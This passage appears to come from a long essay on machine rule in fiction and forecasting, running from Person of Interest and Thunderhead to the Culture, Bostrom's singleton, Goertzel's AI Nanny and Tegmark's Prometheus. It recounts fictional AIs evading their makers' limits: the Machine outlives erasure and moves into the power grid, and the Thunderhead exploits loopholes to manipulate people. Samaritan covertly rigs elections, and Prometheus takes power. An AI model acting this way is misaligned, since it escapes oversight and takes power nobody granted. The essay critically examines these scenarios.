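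In both novels, someone inside the regime has encouraged the rebellion. Wei wants to recruit the rebels in Levin's novel, while Vulcan 2 wants those in Dick's to win, which they do after it is destroyed. Levin's revolt is really against a man, and Dick's begins as a quarrel between two machines, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts both as revolts against a ruling machine.

### The judges inside Sibyl

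Gen Urobuchi created *Psycho-Pass* and wrote most of its first season. In the series, a network called the Sibyl System governs Japan. Scanners in public places read people's mental states and give each person a number, the Crime Coefficient, which measures how likely they are to commit a crime. The police may arrest or kill anyone whose number rises above 100. Their guns, called Dominators, scan the target and fire only if Sibyl approves, though an officer still has to pull the trigger.

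In the first episode, a woman's number rises because a man has kidnapped and terrorised her, and Sibyl's rules now allow the police to kill her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first case, talks to her gently until the number falls. The scanner presumably measured her distress correctly, but it was wrong to treat that distress as guilt.

The opposite mistake protects Shogo Makishima, who commits and arranges murders while his number stays low, so the Dominators won't fire at him. A few other people share this condition, which undermines the claim that Sibyl can judge everybody. Sibyl itself consists of the linked brains of such people, whose crimes the scanners couldn't detect. Joshu Kasei, who appears to be the head of the Public Safety Bureau, is an android that the brains use as a body. Kasei invites Makishima to join them, but he refuses and escapes.

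The public thinks of the Crime Coefficient as a measurement. A patient who might dispute a doctor's diagnosis has no reason to dispute a thermometer reading. But if she knew that a committee of former criminals decided what the thermometer showed, she would want to know who they were and would probably ask for a second opinion.

Sibyl could reply that crime is low and that its members' pasts don't affect their judgement. This might be true, but it would be a reason to tell people and let them decide. By keeping the secret, the brains show that they don't expect people to agree.

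Akane learns the truth and keeps working for Sibyl because she fears what would happen to the country without it. When it orders her to capture Makishima and execute her colleague Shinya Kogami, who has left the police to hunt him, she agrees only if it withdraws the order to kill Kogami, and it accepts. She can bargain because she knows that Sibyl has people inside it who want something from her, while citizens who think Sibyl is a measuring instrument wouldn't think of trying.

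### Why a machine makes good cover

All three stories suggest that people will accept a decision from a machine that they would question from a person, because they assume the machine has nothing to gain. Anyone who secretly controls the machine can use this trust without having to answer for the results. Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" had already used the idea on a smaller scale, with a few men who fool a computer so they can choose the president. Researchers who study AI-assisted coups worry about a related danger.

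*This Perfect Day* fits the claim, since Wei rules the world while the world believes him dead. But the population is on tranquillisers, so it is hard to tell how much of its obedience comes from trust in Uni. It might obey a committee just as readily. The disguise has a clearer effect on people who have escaped the drugs. The Majorcans hate Uni and have sent team after team to destroy it, but before Chip's team met Wei, nobody on the island seems to have known that anyone was behind it.

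*Vulcan's Hammer* supports the claim less well. Vulcan 3's reputation keeps the other directors from noticing what Dill has done, but it doesn't protect Dill from Vulcan 3 or officials from the public. Someone keeps killing Unity's staff, and the Healers plainly blame the organisation as well as the computer. Unlike Wei, Dill gains little from his deception. So the novel shows officials escaping scrutiny, but it doesn't show that they will use this freedom for themselves.

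In *Psycho-Pass* the operators are the machine, since their brains do the judging. The claim still holds in a slightly different form, because Sibyl's members depend on the public believing they aren't people. The system would be just as accurate if everyone knew the truth, but fewer people might accept its verdicts.

Many hidden groups have also tried to rule behind a king or an oracle, but people usually suspect that a king has advisers. In 1381, English rebels professed loyalty to Richard II and demanded the heads of his ministers. The Majorcans opposed Uni, but a computer didn't seem to need ministers, so they planned to attack its cooling equipment.

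## Person of Interest: surveillance powers granted after a staged attack

In *Person of Interest*, an American crime series that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016, a private company bombs a building in New York. Officials think terrorists did it, so they let the company's AI use the government's surveillance feeds. The President in *Colossus* could hand over the missiles on his own authority, but this company has to win over a congressman, a senator, a presidential adviser and an intelligence chief, and most of them have good reasons to refuse.

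### Finch's limits on the Machine

In the series, federal agencies gain the right to read emails and monitor phone calls after September 11, 2001, but can't sift through everything they collect. Harold Finch, a secretive programmer, and his partner Nathan Ingram build a computer that can. They call it the Machine and sell it to the government for one dollar. It predicts violent acts from camera footage, phone calls, purchases and messages.

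Finch worries about how officials would use the Machine, so it gives them very little information. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan-written guide, it adds a person's Social Security number to an FBI or NSA report without revealing the source, and investigators have to work out the rest. Officials can't ask it about a political opponent. They also can't adapt it for other purposes because, according to TV Tropes, Finch encrypted it and supplied no plans. He also ruled out remote access in case a hacker used it to take control.

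Every midnight the Machine erases its memory and rebuilds itself in 1.618 seconds, keeping only its core program and the numbers relevant to national security. It deletes its predictions of ordinary murders, which Finch classes as irrelevant. Ingram thinks the erasure is cruel. Finch replies that letting the Machine grow beyond his code risks humanity's existence. He has some evidence for this, since all but one of the 43 versions he went through tried to escape, kill him or kill one another.

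People die because of these limits. Ingram secretly builds a back door to save some of the people on the discarded list, but Finch finds it and shuts it off. Less than two weeks later, Ingram dies in an attack, and Finch discovers that the Machine had classified him as irrelevant. Finch reopens the back door and recruits John Reese, a former CIA officer, to help people whose numbers the Machine provides.

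Some of the limits also fail. The Machine invents a businessman called Ernest Thornhill, whose company pays people to retype the Machine's encrypted memories after each erasure. Finch had planned for hackers but apparently had not anticipated this method. Later, after a virus forces it to restart, the Machine moves itself into the national power grid. When the government ends the programme, it stops receiving the numbers, but the Machine keeps running and sends them all to Finch's team.

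### Greer finds his buyers

Arthur Claypool, an old classmate of Finch's, was close to finishing a rival system called Samaritan for the NSA when the government cancelled it in 2005. The government cancelled it because it had learned that the Machine would work, though officials said they were protecting civil liberties. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, steals the backup drives and rebuilds Samaritan. Its head, John Greer, used to work for British intelligence. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* traces his politics to 1973, when he discovered that his superior was spying for the KGB and decided that loyalty to a country was an illusion.

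Greer gets his chance when a violent anti-surveillance group called Vigilance leaks documents about Northern Lights, the secret programme that uses the Machine. The official in charge, known only as Control, has to shut the programme down. Greer then offers Senator Ross Garrison a replacement, Samaritan, that "not only listens but obeys". Garrison thinks another surveillance system would be too controversial, so Greer proposes a trial in which Samaritan gets the NSA's New York feeds for 24 hours to find a terrorist.

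As soon as the feeds arrive, Greer tells his technician to look for Finch, the one man he thinks could destroy Samaritan. But the trial also does what he promised, finding several dozen terrorists within four hours, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*. Decima then loses the feeds again, so this first grant of power is limited and the government can take it back.

Garrison now wants to buy Samaritan. Greer says Decima will keep it and supply the government with information, and Garrison objects to giving Decima the feeds for free and then paying for the results. In return, Greer offers him deniability, since Decima can take the blame if there is a civil liberties scandal. The deal would protect Garrison from the voters on whose behalf he is supposed to consent.

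Control is appalled when Garrison asks for her help, but she later agrees. She then tries to persuade Manuel Rivera, an adviser who says the President won't risk another scandal. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, she tells Rivera that Northern Lights once stopped an attack near his children's school and gives him a file warning that Vigilance will do something big within 24 hours. Rivera agrees to read the file but not to the plan.

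That night Vigilance blacks out the city and abducts Rivera, Control, Garrison, Finch and Greer. Its leader, Peter Collier, puts the American government on trial before what he believes is a worldwide audience. He shoots Rivera when Rivera won't cooperate. The jury finds Control guilty, and Finch saves her by confessing that he built the Machine.

Greer's men then break in and take Collier to a nearby roof. According to MetaFilter's rewatch recap, *Person of Interest* (2025), Collier learns there that Greer intercepted the broadcast, so there were never millions of viewers, and that Greer founded Vigilance and recruited him. Greer has the power restored, which sets off a bomb in the courthouse basement that kills everyone inside. Soon afterwards, he has Collier killed, and Garrison promises Samaritan the feeds.

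### What the officials knew

Vigilance had a real grievance. In 2010 the FBI arrested Collier's brother Jesse without telling the family why. Agents had photographed him with a man whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group, but Jesse was only the man's sponsor at Alcoholics Anonymous. He killed himself in jail. An anonymous contact then offered Collier money, a mask and a new name. Two years later, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*, Collier's followers were celebrating taking down a street camera when the same contact told him they needed to do more. Through this contact, Greer pushed a man already ruined by real surveillance abuse towards violence.

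Garrison and Control knew that a private company would own Samaritan, and that the President's adviser thought the President would refuse. They also saw Collier kill Rivera, so they were right to think Vigilance was dangerous. But they didn't know that Greer had created the group or that his people had planted the bomb. During the trial, Greer sat with the other prisoners and appeared to be another victim. The file that alarmed Rivera seems to have come from Samaritan's trial run, which means officials learned about the threat from the company behind it.

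Greer also deceives them about Samaritan. He tells Garrison it will obey, but tells Finch he has no intention of controlling it. When Samaritan comes online and asks for his commands, he replies by asking what its commands are for "us". So even if the bombing had been genuine, Garrison would have been giving the feeds to a system quite different from the one Greer described.

Nolan, who created the series, came up with the idea that Decima was behind Vigilance. This makes the officials look less foolish, perhaps less foolish than they should, since they had accepted private ownership and deniability before the bomb went off. The explosion mostly left them less time for doubts. Finding out who had planted the bomb might have taken weeks, but Garrison made his promise almost at once. An attack that wasn't staged could have rushed him just as badly. He could have granted the feeds temporarily,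 as he had for the trial run, for another day or month while somebody investigated, but nobody seems to have suggested it.

### Whether to kill a congressman

Finch's team had a chance to prevent all this in "Death Benefit", which aired four weeks before the bombing episode. The Machine sends them the number of Roger McCourt, who chairs the House Rules Committee and has spoken out against government surveillance. Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to protect him. After a gunfight with Decima's men, Reese, Finch and Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, hide McCourt in an empty house.

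Finch discovers that McCourt has made a fortune from stock tips in two weeks. McCourt admits that Decima gave him the tips in return for speeding up legislation that would favour Samaritan. A captured Decima agent turns out to have orders to keep McCourt alive. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Reese works out that he and his friends are the threat to McCourt, because the Machine has sent them his number so that they will kill him.

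Finch tells McCourt to drop the deal, then tries to pay him to stop the bill, but McCourt refuses. He says that Decima, unlike the government, can be trusted with surveillance, and that people want protection but "just don't want to know how". Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* notes that Finch told Reese the same thing about protection in the first episode.

Reese is ready to shoot McCourt. He argues that one death would save many, and reminds Finch that the government has been killing people on the Machine's information for years, a job Reese used to do himself. Their friend, the detective Joss Carter, died after they failed to act. Shaw would once have killed McCourt without hesitating, but she has grown used to saving people. She thinks they should trust the Machine now because they have saved people only by trusting it. Finch answers that McCourt is corrupt but not a terrorist,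 and says he is leaving if the Machine wants murder. Reese goes into the next room with his gun but lets McCourt live.

Shaw's argument is weaker than it sounds. The Machine had a good record of spotting people who were about to kill or die, but this was a different kind of request, and it came as a nine-digit number with no explanation. Finch had limited the Machine's output this way to protect people's privacy, but now his friends would have to kill a man based on a guess about what the Machine wanted.

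They had guessed correctly that the Machine wanted Congressman McCourt killed. Root, a hacker who speaks for the Machine, tells them after the bombing that they lost any chance of stopping Samaritan when they spared him. Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, also said in Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014) that the Machine had told them to kill a congressman. Because Finch refused to have McCourt killed, Samaritan goes on to kill a great many people, including Root.

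Finch may still have been right to refuse to kill McCourt, even though the Machine was right about the danger. The team had proof that McCourt had traded on inside information, and a scandal might have forced him out as chairman without anyone dying. Greer also had money and a private terrorist group, so he seems unlikely to have given up because McCourt's committee got a new chairman. Another reason to refuse, which Finch doesn't mention, is that a hidden computer able to have a legislator killed to stop a bill has taken political power that nobody gave it.

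The reviewer for Doux Reviews (2014) had come to trust the Machine deeply and was startled that it would want a man dead for something non-violent. McCourt survived because the Machine had to ask people to kill him, and they could refuse.

### Fifty-eight elections and a day without crime

Samaritan's main mandate is to eliminate threats to US national security, and its second is to eliminate threats to itself. It interprets both loosely and has aims of its own. As in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", most people can't object to being ruled because they never learn that it exists.

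Samaritan founds technology companies on every continent and is interested in a tablet project that would let it watch and influence more Americans. It finds recruits through a puzzle game that starts in a different city every 27 days. It studies people's medical histories, relationships and reading habits, and marks those who depart from social norms as deviants. It also blocks research that might produce a competitor. According to TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5*, it rigs a governor's election and has someone assassinated to install its own candidate, and it has done this 57 more times around the country. The voters still have ballots and a governor, but don't know that they have lost their self-determination.

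Samaritan disguises its killings as ordinary misfortunes. In one case it gets a mentally unstable man fired, expecting him to break down. He goes on a killing spree, and the person Samaritan wanted dead is among the victims and looks like an unlucky bystander.

At the end of the fourth season, Control hears of a coming "correction" and prepares for an attack on the Supreme Court. Instead, Samaritan's agents quietly remove criminals, troublemakers and disloyal officials across the country. They also seize Control, whose investigation has helped them identify disloyal officials. She had helped give Samaritan its power, and by the time she doubts it she cannot take that power back. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan said that the most frightening dystopia was "the one you can't see", where people think everything looks great.

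In "The Cold War", Samaritan demonstrates its power over New York without the public knowing it is responsible. For one day the trains run perfectly and there is almost no crime, partly because Samaritan's agents execute guilty people without trial. The next day, it fills the city with crime and chaos to draw out the Machine. The two systems then talk through human representatives. Samaritan says that people need structure or they will destroy themselves, and the Machine replies that it has a moral code and Samaritan doesn't. The first day is the best evidence for Samaritan's rule, but the second undermines it by showing that Samaritan can withdraw the benefits whenever it likes.

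### The Machine compared with Samaritan

The series portrays the Machine as better than Samaritan, but not as harmless. When it hides in the power grid, it forbids its maintenance staff to look inside its equipment, and one man who looks disappears. After Samaritan nearly destroys it, Finch rebuilds it without the nightly erasure and lets his team question it directly. It now keeps its memories but at first has no sense of time, so it relives every violent thing its friends have done as if it were happening that day, and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by using photographs to remind it of the people they have saved together.

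It is hard to say how much good Finch's limits did, because the Machine and Samaritan differ in the people around them as well as in their design. Finch taught the Machine to value life and argued with it, whereas Greer wanted Samaritan to rule. Finch blames Greer and Decima for corrupting Samaritan, and Greer denies it. The series gives viewers little basis for deciding who is right, because nobody ever runs Samaritan with a better owner or gives the Machine to Greer.

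Rhee (2018), in *Study on Significance of Artificial Intelligence in TV show, Person of Interest*, argues that the series is less about which AI people should build than about the attitudes citizens should bring to an age of AI, including a suspicion of blind faith in machines. This argument fits Garrison and McCourt, who could have asked harder questions, better than it fits the public, since hardly anyone knows there is an AI. Collier, despite his crimes, is the one who asks Finch in public whether he considered people's rights while building the Machine.

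In the last episodes, Finch steals a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. Samaritan tries to talk him out of using it. The Machine could release the virus itself but leaves the choice to Finch, who releases it. A copy of the Machine survives on a satellite. A week later it downloads itself to Finch's computers, calls Shaw on a payphone and starts watching people again.

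## The Thunderhead and the Culture: machine rule that works

Unlike Samaritan, which hides from the people it rules, the AI in Neal Shusterman's trilogy, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), governs the world openly. Most people can talk to it whenever they like. They call it the Thunderhead because it grew out of "the cloud", the computers that store people's files today. Over two centuries, it has eliminated disease, war, poverty and death, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Neal Shusterman blurs the line between ‘real’ and digital life*. Life is at least as comfortable in Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people in which machines called Minds run almost everything.

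Shusterman (2018) says in *‘Thunderhead’ author Neal Shusterman discusses the future of artificial intelligence* that he wanted to resist the instinct to make an artificial intelligence sinister. He describes the Thunderhead as wise, free of ego and "incapable of error". Nobody could be sure of that about a real ruler, so the trilogy can't show that a real handover would be safe. But it can help identify problems that better engineering won't fix, which are those that remain even when the machine is kind, competent and open about being in charge.

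### The one power people kept

In the first novel, Scythe Curie writes in her journal that people gave the Thunderhead power because it was incorruptible and knew how to do things governments had failed to do, such as end hunger. She doesn't mention a vote. She writes that politicians and dictators objected, but they no longer mattered.

People withheld one power from the Thunderhead, the power to kill. Once nobody died of age or illness, and doctors could revive the victims of accidents, the population could grow without limit. People decided that somebody had to kill a certain number every year, and that this required a conscience, which nobody could prove the Thunderhead had. They gave the job to scythes, people who each kill, or "glean", about 260 people a year. Nobody may revive someone a scythe has gleaned.

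The Thunderhead can't overrule scythes, punish them or even speak to them, and they obey ten commandments of their own instead of its laws. It has good reason to accept this because, as the study-guide publisher SuperSummary explains, people would come to fear and resent it if it took part in creating or ending life. Even if it chose fairly who died, they would probably start to doubt everything else it did.

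But the arrangement leaves scythes answerable only to one another. Their commandments forbid bias and malice, and other scythes are supposed to enforce them. Scythe Goddard, who enjoys killing and prefers massacres, gets away with it partly because he has leverage over the regional leader, whose secret daughter lives in Goddard's house. The public doesn't restrain scythes either, because a scythe can give people a year's immunity by letting them kiss his ring, so they have a strong reason to flatter scythes rather than complain.

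Goddard's apprentice Rowan beheads him, then murders other corrupt scythes. A follower attaches Goddard's head to the body of Rowan's best friend, so Goddard, like Wei in *This Perfect Day*, lives on in a younger man's body. Goddard sinks the artificial island where the scythes' world leaders meet and blames Rowan. In *The Toll*, according to SuperSummary, he becomes leader of the scythes in MidMerica and ends the quota, so they can kill as many people as they like.

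The scythedom, the one thing human beings still control, is therefore the worst-run thing in the world. But ordinary people can't elect scythes, take them to court or remove them, and most countries hold even minor officials more accountable than that. This weakens the case for giving the Thunderhead the scythes' work too, though Curie herself wonders whether it would have done a better job. The founders of the scythedom did hide a fail-safe, a set of engineered diseases that would kill at random and make scythes unnecessary, but they provided little that could stop one bad scythe.

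### How the Thunderhead gets around its own rules

The Thunderhead obeys the ban on interfering with scythes, though nobody could force it to, but it looks for loopholes. When Citra, another apprentice, dies in a fall, it talks to her while she is being revived, reasoning that she isn't an apprentice while she is dead. It gives her a name that leads her to her teacher, Scythe Faraday, whom everyone believes dead.

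The Thunderhead also acts through other people. According to SuperSummary, it tries to influence Rowan, Citra and a student called Greyson Tolliver because it is limited in what it can do itself. When somebody plans to kill Citra after she becomes a scythe, the Thunderhead arranges for Greyson to learn just enough to want to prevent it. He saves her, but the authorities punish him for meddling in scythe business. He loses his place at the academy that trains the Thunderhead's officials and becomes an "unsavory", the status the Thunderhead gives to troublemakers.

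The Thunderhead practically brought Greyson up, because his parents took little interest in him. But it may not speak to unsavories, so now it can't explain to him what it has done. Bookishelf's *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman* highlights the scene in which Greyson begs the Thunderhead for a sign. No rule prevents it from switching off lights, so it blacks out the whole city for 1.3 seconds, but his eyes are shut and he misses it.

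This obeys the wording of the ban, but the ban was meant to leave scythe business to human beings, and Greyson is only there because the Thunderhead manoeuvred him into place. He might well have agreed to help if it had told him what he would lose by helping. It couldn't tell him without breaking the rule, so a limit meant to protect people from the Thunderhead left him no chance to refuse.

After the island sinks, the Thunderhead declares everyone on Earth unsavory except Greyson. It keeps the food and electricity coming but speaks only to him. This is collective punishment, since most of these people had no way to restrain a scythe. It breaks no rule, because the Thunderhead decides who counts as unsavory.

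### Its case for ruling, and its experiments

The Thunderhead narrates passages between the chapters of the second novel. It calls itself the child that has become the parent, and says it would end its existence rather than crush the world. It also says, "Humans learn from their mistakes. I cannot. I make no mistakes," in a passage that the publisher, Simon & Schuster, prints with its description of the book.

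The Thunderhead claims the right to rule because of its results and its good character. Shusterman asks whether "I am always right" is arrogance or just a fact, and whether choices that secure the Thunderhead's power serve itself or humanity. The people living under it can't easily judge this, since it supplies most of what they know about how well it governs. Although it never makes mistakes, the Thunderhead suspects that perfect care may be bad for people, and wonders whether its relationship with them must change before they can grow. It shares these doubts with the reader but not with its citizens, so they can't respond.

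Most of the world lives under the same laws, but the Thunderhead has set aside seven Charter Regions, one on each continent, to try out others. In Nepal nobody may hold a job. In Texas it practises what it calls benevolent anarchy, with few laws and few consequences, and it admits the results are mixed. People can move in or out freely. The Thunderhead watches which regions grow and applies what works there to other places.

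This is a generous way to run a world, and few of the other ruling systems offer anything like it. Even Multivac, whose rule was mild, put everyone under the same terms. But the Thunderhead chooses the experiments and decides what they have proved. Texans who wanted to make their anarchy permanent would need its agreement, and people who move to Texas for different rules are still ruled by the Thunderhead. *Publishers Weekly*, in a review that Apple reprints, calls the arrangement "benevolent totalitarian rule", and the existence of the Charter Regions is consistent with that description.

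The Thunderhead's respect for people's choices also has a limit. In *The Toll* it takes over the body of a ship's captain, Jeri Soberanis, without asking, because it wants to know what it is like to be human. Greyson, who is closer to it than anyone, is so angry that he stops speaking to it. His anger is more persuasive than Shusterman's claim that every choice the Thunderhead makes is right by definition, which would include this one.

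### The Culture's many Minds

Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, counts ten books published between 1987 and 2012 and treats them as Banks's "personal utopia". The Culture's people live for 350 to 400 years, don't need money, and can produce drugs in their own glands by thinking about it. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. A Mind usually runs each Orbital, and another runs each starship.

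*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how this came about. Ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that owned them, and relied on one another to stay independent. Banks thinks rulers would find it hard to keep control in space, because a self-supporting habitat can leave, and destroying it also destroys whatever the ruler wanted from it. Artificial intelligences joined the breakaway ships and habitats at about the same time. Nobody ever handed control to one machine, and the Culture still has no capital or central authority.

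The Minds don't need people, and Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds an explanation for their kindness in the novel *Look to Windward* (2000). Other civilisations have built "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, and these almost immediately leave the physical universe. The Culture's AIs keep something of the character of the species that first made them, and Fetlińska argues that this makes them capable of feeling for people. Even so, in *Excession* (1996), some Minds drift so far from the Culture's values that the others destroy them. The Culture therefore depends partly on its Minds policing one another, a safeguard the Thunderhead's subjects don't have.

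It also holds votes. According to Banks, anyone may propose a referendum on anything at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On local questions, anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while humans serve in rotation as go-betweens. There are no written laws. Rude people stop getting invitations to parties, and a murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows him for life to make sure he doesn't do it again.

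Voting matters less on a starship, where the Mind and the ship are practically the same thing. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. He is joking, but his essay gives no example of people outvoting the Minds on anything the Minds care about.

### The vote for war

The Culture's most important vote, held before the events of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire that is conquering its neighbours. *The Culture*, an archived encyclopedia article, describes a direct vote of trillions. The war that follows lasts more than 48 years and kills 851.4 billion beings, according to SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*.

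The novel's hero, Horza, fights for the Idirans because he hates the Culture's machines. He can't believe that the Culture's ordinary people wanted the war, "no matter how they had voted". He has an obvious motive for thinking so, but his suspicion has some basis. The voters grew up speaking Marain, a language that *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, The New Atlantis, 2009) says the Minds invented to shape how its speakers think. Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for her doctorate, that Marain encourages people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, so it isn't culturally neutral.

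All voters learn their language and values from somebody, though, and what happened to the losing side suggests that this vote was real. Banks explains that ships and habitats voted separately, and those that opposed the war declared themselves neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals were still outside the main Culture long after the war. People who had grown up with Marain and the Minds were able to vote no on the most serious question the Culture ever faced, then leave and take their homes with them. The members of Levin's Family, on their monthly tranquillisers, could never have done this.

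### Whether leaving is enough

Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival in a new one so that they don't start with too great an advantage, and it may interfere later. These restrictions are reasonable when a man wants to set himself up as god of some backward planet. (The Culture first tries to interest such people in elaborate games, and the Thunderhead similarly provides clubs where unsavories can start fights with staff hired for the purpose.) But someone who only wants to live without Minds must also give up the Culture's medicine, and will still be watched by it.

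The Culture's citizens are in a similar position to an employee whose house and doctor come with her job. She is free to resign, but she will put up with a lot before she does, even if her employer has never threatened her. The citizens have much more to lose by leaving and, as far as most of them can see, nothing to complain about.

The freedom to leave answers part of the objection from self-determination. Someone who can leave isn't a prisoner, and Underhill, shut in a house with no doorknobs, would have welcomed the choice. But an emigrant gives up her say in the place she leaves. The Peace faction comes closer to self-determination because whole communities left together. They rejected the war, but they took their Minds with them and didn't try governing themselves without machines.

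Having many Minds is also a limited safeguard. In *Excession*, one ship reads people's thoughts, although the Culture regards the contents of a mind as sacrosanct. The other Minds call it Meatfucker and shun it, but they don't stop it. Checks among the Minds also don't by themselves give humans a say in government, just as medieval villagers didn't gain one when barons kept each other in check.

People outside the Culture can't vote on what its Minds do to them or opt out of it. Jacobs recounts how the Minds secretly encouraged a movement against the caste system of the Chelgrians, a species descended from predators, and set off a civil war that killed billions. When Roberts raised this case, Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the Culture at least admitted its mistake and would use what it learned to make later interventions safer. The Culture's fallibility is more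 believable than the Thunderhead's perfect record, but it was the Chelgrians who suffered from the mistake.

### Pets

Critics of the Culture like to call its humans pets, a word Banks used himself. In his essay he writes that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because the ship doesn't need them. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, applies the idea to the whole civilisation. He finds its people suspiciously alike, since they far outnumber the people on Earth and yet apparently include no sociopaths. He suspects that the Minds have bred or persuaded them to be harmless. In his view they are pets who get plenty of treats but have no real influence.

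Boucher and McAvan (2026) make a more political criticism in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, arguing that the Culture novels present as normal a "post-political order" in which superintelligent systems govern on everyone's behalf and people are resigned to paternalistic guidance. They also point out that Banks wrote with irony and gave the Culture's enemies some good lines. Horza, one of those enemies, tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines."

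Banks didn't accept that the machines were in charge of people's lives. He told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", as well as of the drones and Minds, because nobody has to work and people do things for fun. They make art although almost any Mind could do it better, whereas Gay, in "With Folded Hands", gives up the violin because the machines play it better. This is a good answer to the charge that life under the Minds must be empty. But he means unthinking technology, and a citizen who can order any house she likes still can't give orders to the Mind that runs her Orbital.

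Some readers who replied to *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* accept the comparison with pets and don't mind it much. One says that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would want the program Stockfish to choose his moves. He adds that the Culture would have lost the Idiran War if humans had made the final decisions. He is probably right about the war, but chess players already agree that they want to win, while the Culture had to decide whether to fight at all. Banks wrote that a planned economy needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens in choosing its goals. By that standard, the Minds can plan the battles as long as people really decide whether to fight. The vote on the war came close to meeting that standard, though the Minds voted too and had designed the voters' language.

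The comparison with pets leaves out much of what the Culture's citizens can do. They can call a referendum, look up almost anything the Minds know, and leave with a few million others if they disapprove of a war. But philosophers who think that freedom means having no master, even a kind one, would reply that the Minds could take all this away.

Another reader suggests an AI that promises to intervene in human affairs only to stop other AIs, and then proposes increasing its help until people have the best mix of comfort and control. The Thunderhead's rule against interfering with scythes is a narrower version of that promise, and it kept the rule while Goddard was killing people by the thousand. Whoever decided how much the AI should help would have to decide whether it should keep its promise in a case like that, and ordinary people would need some way to get rid of Goddard themselves.

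## Life 3.0 and AI 2027: scenarios written by AI researchers and forecasters

An AI researcher had published a plan in 2011 that was close to what the reader of the Culture novels wanted, an AI that would intervene only to stop other AIs. By then some people who study AI had begun to treat a single ruling machine as something people might build. A few later borrowed the novelists' methods and wrote stories with invented companies and politicians to work out what AI might do. Unlike Shusterman, who could simply make the Thunderhead incapable of error, a forecaster has to explain how anyone would build such a machine and why everyone else would let it take over.

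### The singleton and the AI Nanny

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) gave the name *singleton* to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A friendly superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Jones's Colossus does not quite qualify, because Bostrom excludes a world government that has aliens within reach, and Colossus had the Martians. All singletons can solve coordination problems, such as an arms race that no country dares to leave first. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. People can emigrate from a badly run country or copy neighbours who are doing better, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom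 thinks it might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) describes a ruling system that he might actually want. Goertzel, who ran two AI companies, believed that technology was making mass destruction easier and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. His AI Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its mandate would be to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its work, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inclined not to change its own goals, and not to do anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

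Goertzel raises objections to his own proposal and answers them candidly. He asks what would happen if, soon after switching the Nanny on, people noticed a fatal flaw and could not undo the mistake. His entire answer is "Oops." He calls the idea odious, but says government is odious too, and asks for a realistic alternative that is less odious. One reader replied by asking whether he had ever watched *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

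The Nanny is much less revocable than its time limit suggests. When the 200 years are up, it gives power to another AI rather than back to people, and Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny if the hard problems are still unsolved. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

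There is also a technical objection. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the website GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the plan is nearly useless, since the Nanny was supposed to provide time to solve those problems. Goertzel's best reply is that the Nanny would barely modify itself, so its builders could skip the hardest problem, keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites its own mind. They would still have to write down the goals, though, and Sledge failed at that even with a motto of nine or ten words.

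### Life 3.0

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at designing better AIs. The Omegas keep it cut off from the internet because they fear losing control of it. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs meant for people, then by making films, and then by designing products that the Omegas sell through front companies.

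The Omegas use the profits to set up news channels, which win the public's trust through good reporting and then start to steer its opinions. Politicians the Omegas favour promise lower taxes, smaller armies and open borders. National governments shrink, and an alliance the Omegas control takes over their services. The alliance eventually becomes a world government, and most people are better off. The story ends before the Omegas reveal what they mean to do with the planet.

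Nobody in the story chooses to be ruled by Prometheus, because the public has never heard of it. People choose the films, the news and the candidates, and presumably most would say they chose freely. But they are like Levin's Family, who think they know what governs them but don't know who controls it. The Omegas treat the public much better than Wei treats the Family, but they could stop at any time, and no one outside the team would understand what had changed.

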